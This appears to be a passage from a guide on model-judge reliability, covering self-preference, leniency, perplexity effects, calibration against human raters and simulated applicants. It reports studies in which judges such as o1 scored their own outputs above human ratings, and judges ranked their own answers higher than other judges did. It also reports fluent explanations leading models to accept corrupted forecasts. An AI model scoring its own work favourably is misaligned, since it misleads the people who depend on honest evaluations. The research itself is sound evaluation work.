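On the diabetes task, each model had five attempts and received the settings and scores of all its previous ones. A language model reviewed the fourth attempt in 420 runs. It classified 69% of the responses as using the earlier results accurately and 16% as contradicting them or repeating a failed proposal without acknowledging it. The rest didn't mention the earlier results.

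Attempts with accurate use were only slightly more successful. They produced a new best score in 32 of 290 cases (11.0%), compared with 8 of 130 (6.2%) for attempts without it, and the 95% interval for the correlation includes zero. The scores were also coarse, as nearly half of the 40 new bests came from classifying one more of 116 patients correctly. A simulated rater who refers to an earlier version of a letter may therefore gain little from having seen it.

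### A model that marked its own feedback up

Chen, Haldar and colleagues compared a model judge's scores with those of people who did not know who had written each text. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 pieces of feedback on students' descriptions of short programs, and OpenAI's o1 wrote another 90. Three of the researchers, all experienced with this type of question, scored every piece out of 10. They gave o1 an average of 8.50. The assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63, and only two assistants averaged higher than o1.

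Then o1 scored the same texts. It gave its own feedback higher marks than the researchers had, and the assistants' feedback lower marks. Both differences were especially large for how well the feedback acknowledged what students had got right. On a coefficient that allows for chance, o1's agreement with each researcher was between 0.31 and 0.41, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 among the researchers themselves.

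The study can't show that o1 favoured its own writing in particular, because it included no feedback by other models. o1 might favour any model's prose. It might also give more weight to length than people do; its feedback averaged 61 words and the assistants' about 35. The researchers had practised together on 60 texts before scoring the rest, while o1 had only the written criteria. o1 also misjudged the assistants' feedback, rating one assistant about as highly as another whom the researchers had scored 2.6 points higher. The data date from late 2024, so newer judges may behave differently.

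### Telling self-preference from leniency

A self-preferring judge scores its own text higher than the text deserves, while a lenient one scores everything higher. In this example, two judges score letters that they wrote themselves and letters by other writers:

| | Human raters | Lenient judge | Self-preferring judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own letters | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Letters by other writers | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

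Both judges rank their own letters first, but the human raters also rank those letters first, so the ranking alone is not evidence of bias. To measure self-preference, the bank can subtract the judge's error on other writers' letters from its error on its own. This gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the lenient judge and 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7 for the self-preferring one.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that counting how often a judge picks its own answer cannot separate bias from quality, because a strong model's answer may be the best one. The count can also miss bias in a weak model, which might move its own answer from eighth place to sixth every time without ever ranking it first.

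*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. Using ranks removes the effect of a judge being lenient overall. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The two GPT judges were the most biased, although their answers came only second and fourth in overall quality.

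Other results give less reason to distrust model judges. A judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. To account for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a similarly capable model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the excess as self-preference. If a judge picked its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time, only 4 percentage points would count.

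Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections so that writing style could not affect the result. When the judges did not know who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A bank that uses a model judge should therefore remove any mention of who wrote a letter.

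### Familiar wording

The results of Chae and colleagues fit an explanation based on style. A text has low perplexity for a model when the model gives its words high probabilities. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, since the model tends to produce words it gives high probabilities. Chen, Haldar and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, whoever had written it. If low perplexity is the main cause, a judge could favour its own letters without recognising them as its own. It would also favour letters by other models trained on similar text.

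Wording can affect scores for content, too. In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026), an expert in physics education scored 116 students' explanations separately for their grasp of the physics and their language. AI scores for the physics were too low for students who wrote poorly. Only one expert provided the scores used for comparison, but the finding suggests that a judge asked to rate clarity and correctness separately may still mark correctness down for poor wording.

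### High marks and no better decisions

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen and colleagues tested whether highly rated explanations help with tasks. The explanations turned SHAP values for forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use into prose. Explanations from the same process had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 in an earlier study, also from model judges. The "users" were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had written the explanations as well. No person took part. The models answered correctly this often:

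| Task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of a forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in another experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate errors after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise reliable forecasts | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise unreliable forecasts | 30.0% | 15.0% |

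None of the gains was significant, but the results don't rule out useful ones. For the task in the top row, the interval runs from roughly halving the odds of a correct answer to raising them by half. The top two rows report the same task with the same kinds of information, at a temperature of 0, yet their accuracy with explanations differs by almost nine points. Differences in the prompts or between runs may matter more than the explanations.

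The last row shows the strongest result. The researchers had corrupted the inputs to some forecasts, and the explanations described the resulting SHAP values as if nothing were wrong. The models accepted 85% of the unreliable forecasts with these explanations and 70% without them.

The evidence that any text at all raised the models' confidence is weaker. Their confidence rose when they were given explanations from a different forecast, but the increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

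These results may not carry over to people. The models could read the SHAP values, which they had with or without the prose. A loan applicant who can't understand those values might learn a good deal from a paragraph that gives a model no new information. Lukassen and colleagues instead expect fluent text to mislead people even more. Finding out which is right would require an experiment with people.

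### Judges from other families

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from another company's family of models. The judge then never scores its own text, but it may still favour text like its own. *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even outside their own family.

Adding more judges reduces only the errors they don't share. If the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.4 points and each judge's own part has one of 0.6, the average of *m* judges has a typical error of √(0.4² + 0.6²/m), which is 0.72 points for one judge, 0.48 for five and 0.41 for fifty. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found signs of such shared errors. When judges rated how wordy a text was, their ratings correlated with its length much more strongly than people's did (r =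 0.87 versus 0.44). The 14 judges in the rice-farming study also gave scores that were too high on average for every criterion.

### Checking a judge against people

Chen, Haldar and colleagues recommend having experts score a representative sample of the texts to measure the size and direction of the judge's bias. The bank could have a judge score 1,000 letters and people score 100 of them, chosen at random. If the judge's average for all 1,000 letters is 4.4, and people score the sample 0.6 lower on average than the judge does, the corrected average is 3.8. If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correction has a standard error of 0.1.

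Applying the same correction to every letter's rating does not remove self-preference. If the judge overrates its own letters by 0.8 and human-written ones by 0.2, its own letters are still 0.6 too far ahead after the correction. The sample therefore has to include enough letters by each writer to estimate a separate correction for each.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a judge's overall accuracy or correlation with people can hide its peculiarities. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues found an example when they had six models sort 920 explanations into types. On one measure of agreement with two human evaluators, Command R+ scored 0.87, almost as high as the 0.88 between the evaluators. But it had put 894 explanations in one category, where the evaluators had put 406 and 229. It ranked last on a second measure, which penalised overuse of one category.

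### Narrower questions

To reduce self-preference, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues had GPT-4o answer only their 13 narrow yes-or-no questions about each explanation and worked out the verdict from its answers, rather than asking it whether the explanation was good. The share of "bad" verdicts was low, and about the same for GPT-4o's own explanations as for other models'.

The researchers credit the format for this, but they did not also ask GPT-4o for an overall verdict, so there is no evidence that it would have favoured itself if they had. Few explanations counted as bad, which also left little room for a difference to show.

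The questions also don't test whether the explanation is factually accurate. The judge's instructions were to ignore whether the answer being explained was correct and to consider only whether the evidence was plausible. The bank's false sentence about the credit cards could therefore pass all 13 checks. To catch it, the bank would have to add questions that it can answer from the SHAP list, such as "Does the letter say that the credit cards lowered the estimated risk?" Such a question depends less on the judge's taste, though the judge can still misread the letter.

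### Telling a judge about its bias

Murugaboopathy and colleagues measured a model judge's bias and described it in the judge's prompt. The judge, GPT-5-mini, marked steps in mathematical solutions as correct or incorrect, and was too strict. The researchers added to the prompt that it had marked 83.1% of steps correct when the true share was 91.3%, and listed the kinds of step it had underrated. On 1,000 other steps, the gap between the shares that GPT-5-mini and the experts marked correct fell from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9.

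The judge's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, but calling every step sound would have scored 91.6%. On a set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The message made the judge less strict but not much better at telling sound steps from unsound ones.

The correction can also do harm. On a balanced set of tasks for web agents, the judge's share of positive grades was nearly right before the correction and off by 38.6 points after it. Murugaboopathy and colleagues therefore apply the correction only when the measured bias is clearly larger than chance would produce, and undo it if it doesn't reduce the bias on newly labelled examples. The re-grading takes few resources, but the method needs hundreds of expert labels and works less reliably with fewer than 500.

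That study did not grade explanations for readers or test for self-preference. A bank using the method could tell a judge model that it had overrated the letters it wrote, but would first have to reveal which letters those were. In the experiments by Chae and colleagues, that information was enough to bias the scores.

### Imitating an applicant

A prompt can ask a model to answer as a doctor or as a loan applicant. Kenny and colleagues found lower average agreement on the diabetes task, which had professional participants, than on the hidden-rule, income and film tasks, which did not. But the tasks also differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that lay people are easier for a model to imitate.

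A model may, on the contrary, predict experts' ratings better than applicants'. It may well have the knowledge an expert uses to rate a letter, but to rate the letter as an applicant would, it has to predict the effects of lacking that knowledge. For example, a model knows what a debt-to-income ratio is but has to guess how many applicants would be confused by the phrase. In the *XplainLLM* study, GPT-3.5's scores were closer to the experts' averages than to the crowd workers', though this may only be because it rated leniently.

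Models reproduce some human reactions. In explanations of their ratings of the loan advice, most of the 14 models expressed more willingness to make changes they described as easy, and less when the effort seemed out of proportion. People had reacted the same way.

Running a model repeatedly doesn't produce the variety of a real panel. Kenny and colleagues collected 77 sets of film ratings from each model, and stress that these are not 77 people. Runs differ by chance rather than because of applicants' circumstances, so a simulated applicant wouldn't know, for example, that a real applicant's file leaves out the income from her second job.

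The bank could test how well a model imitates each group by having applicants and data scientists rate the same 40 letters for clarity, and having the model rate them twice, once in each role. If the model's ratings as an applicant follow the data scientists' ratings more closely than the applicants', giving it that role has had little effect on how it rates.
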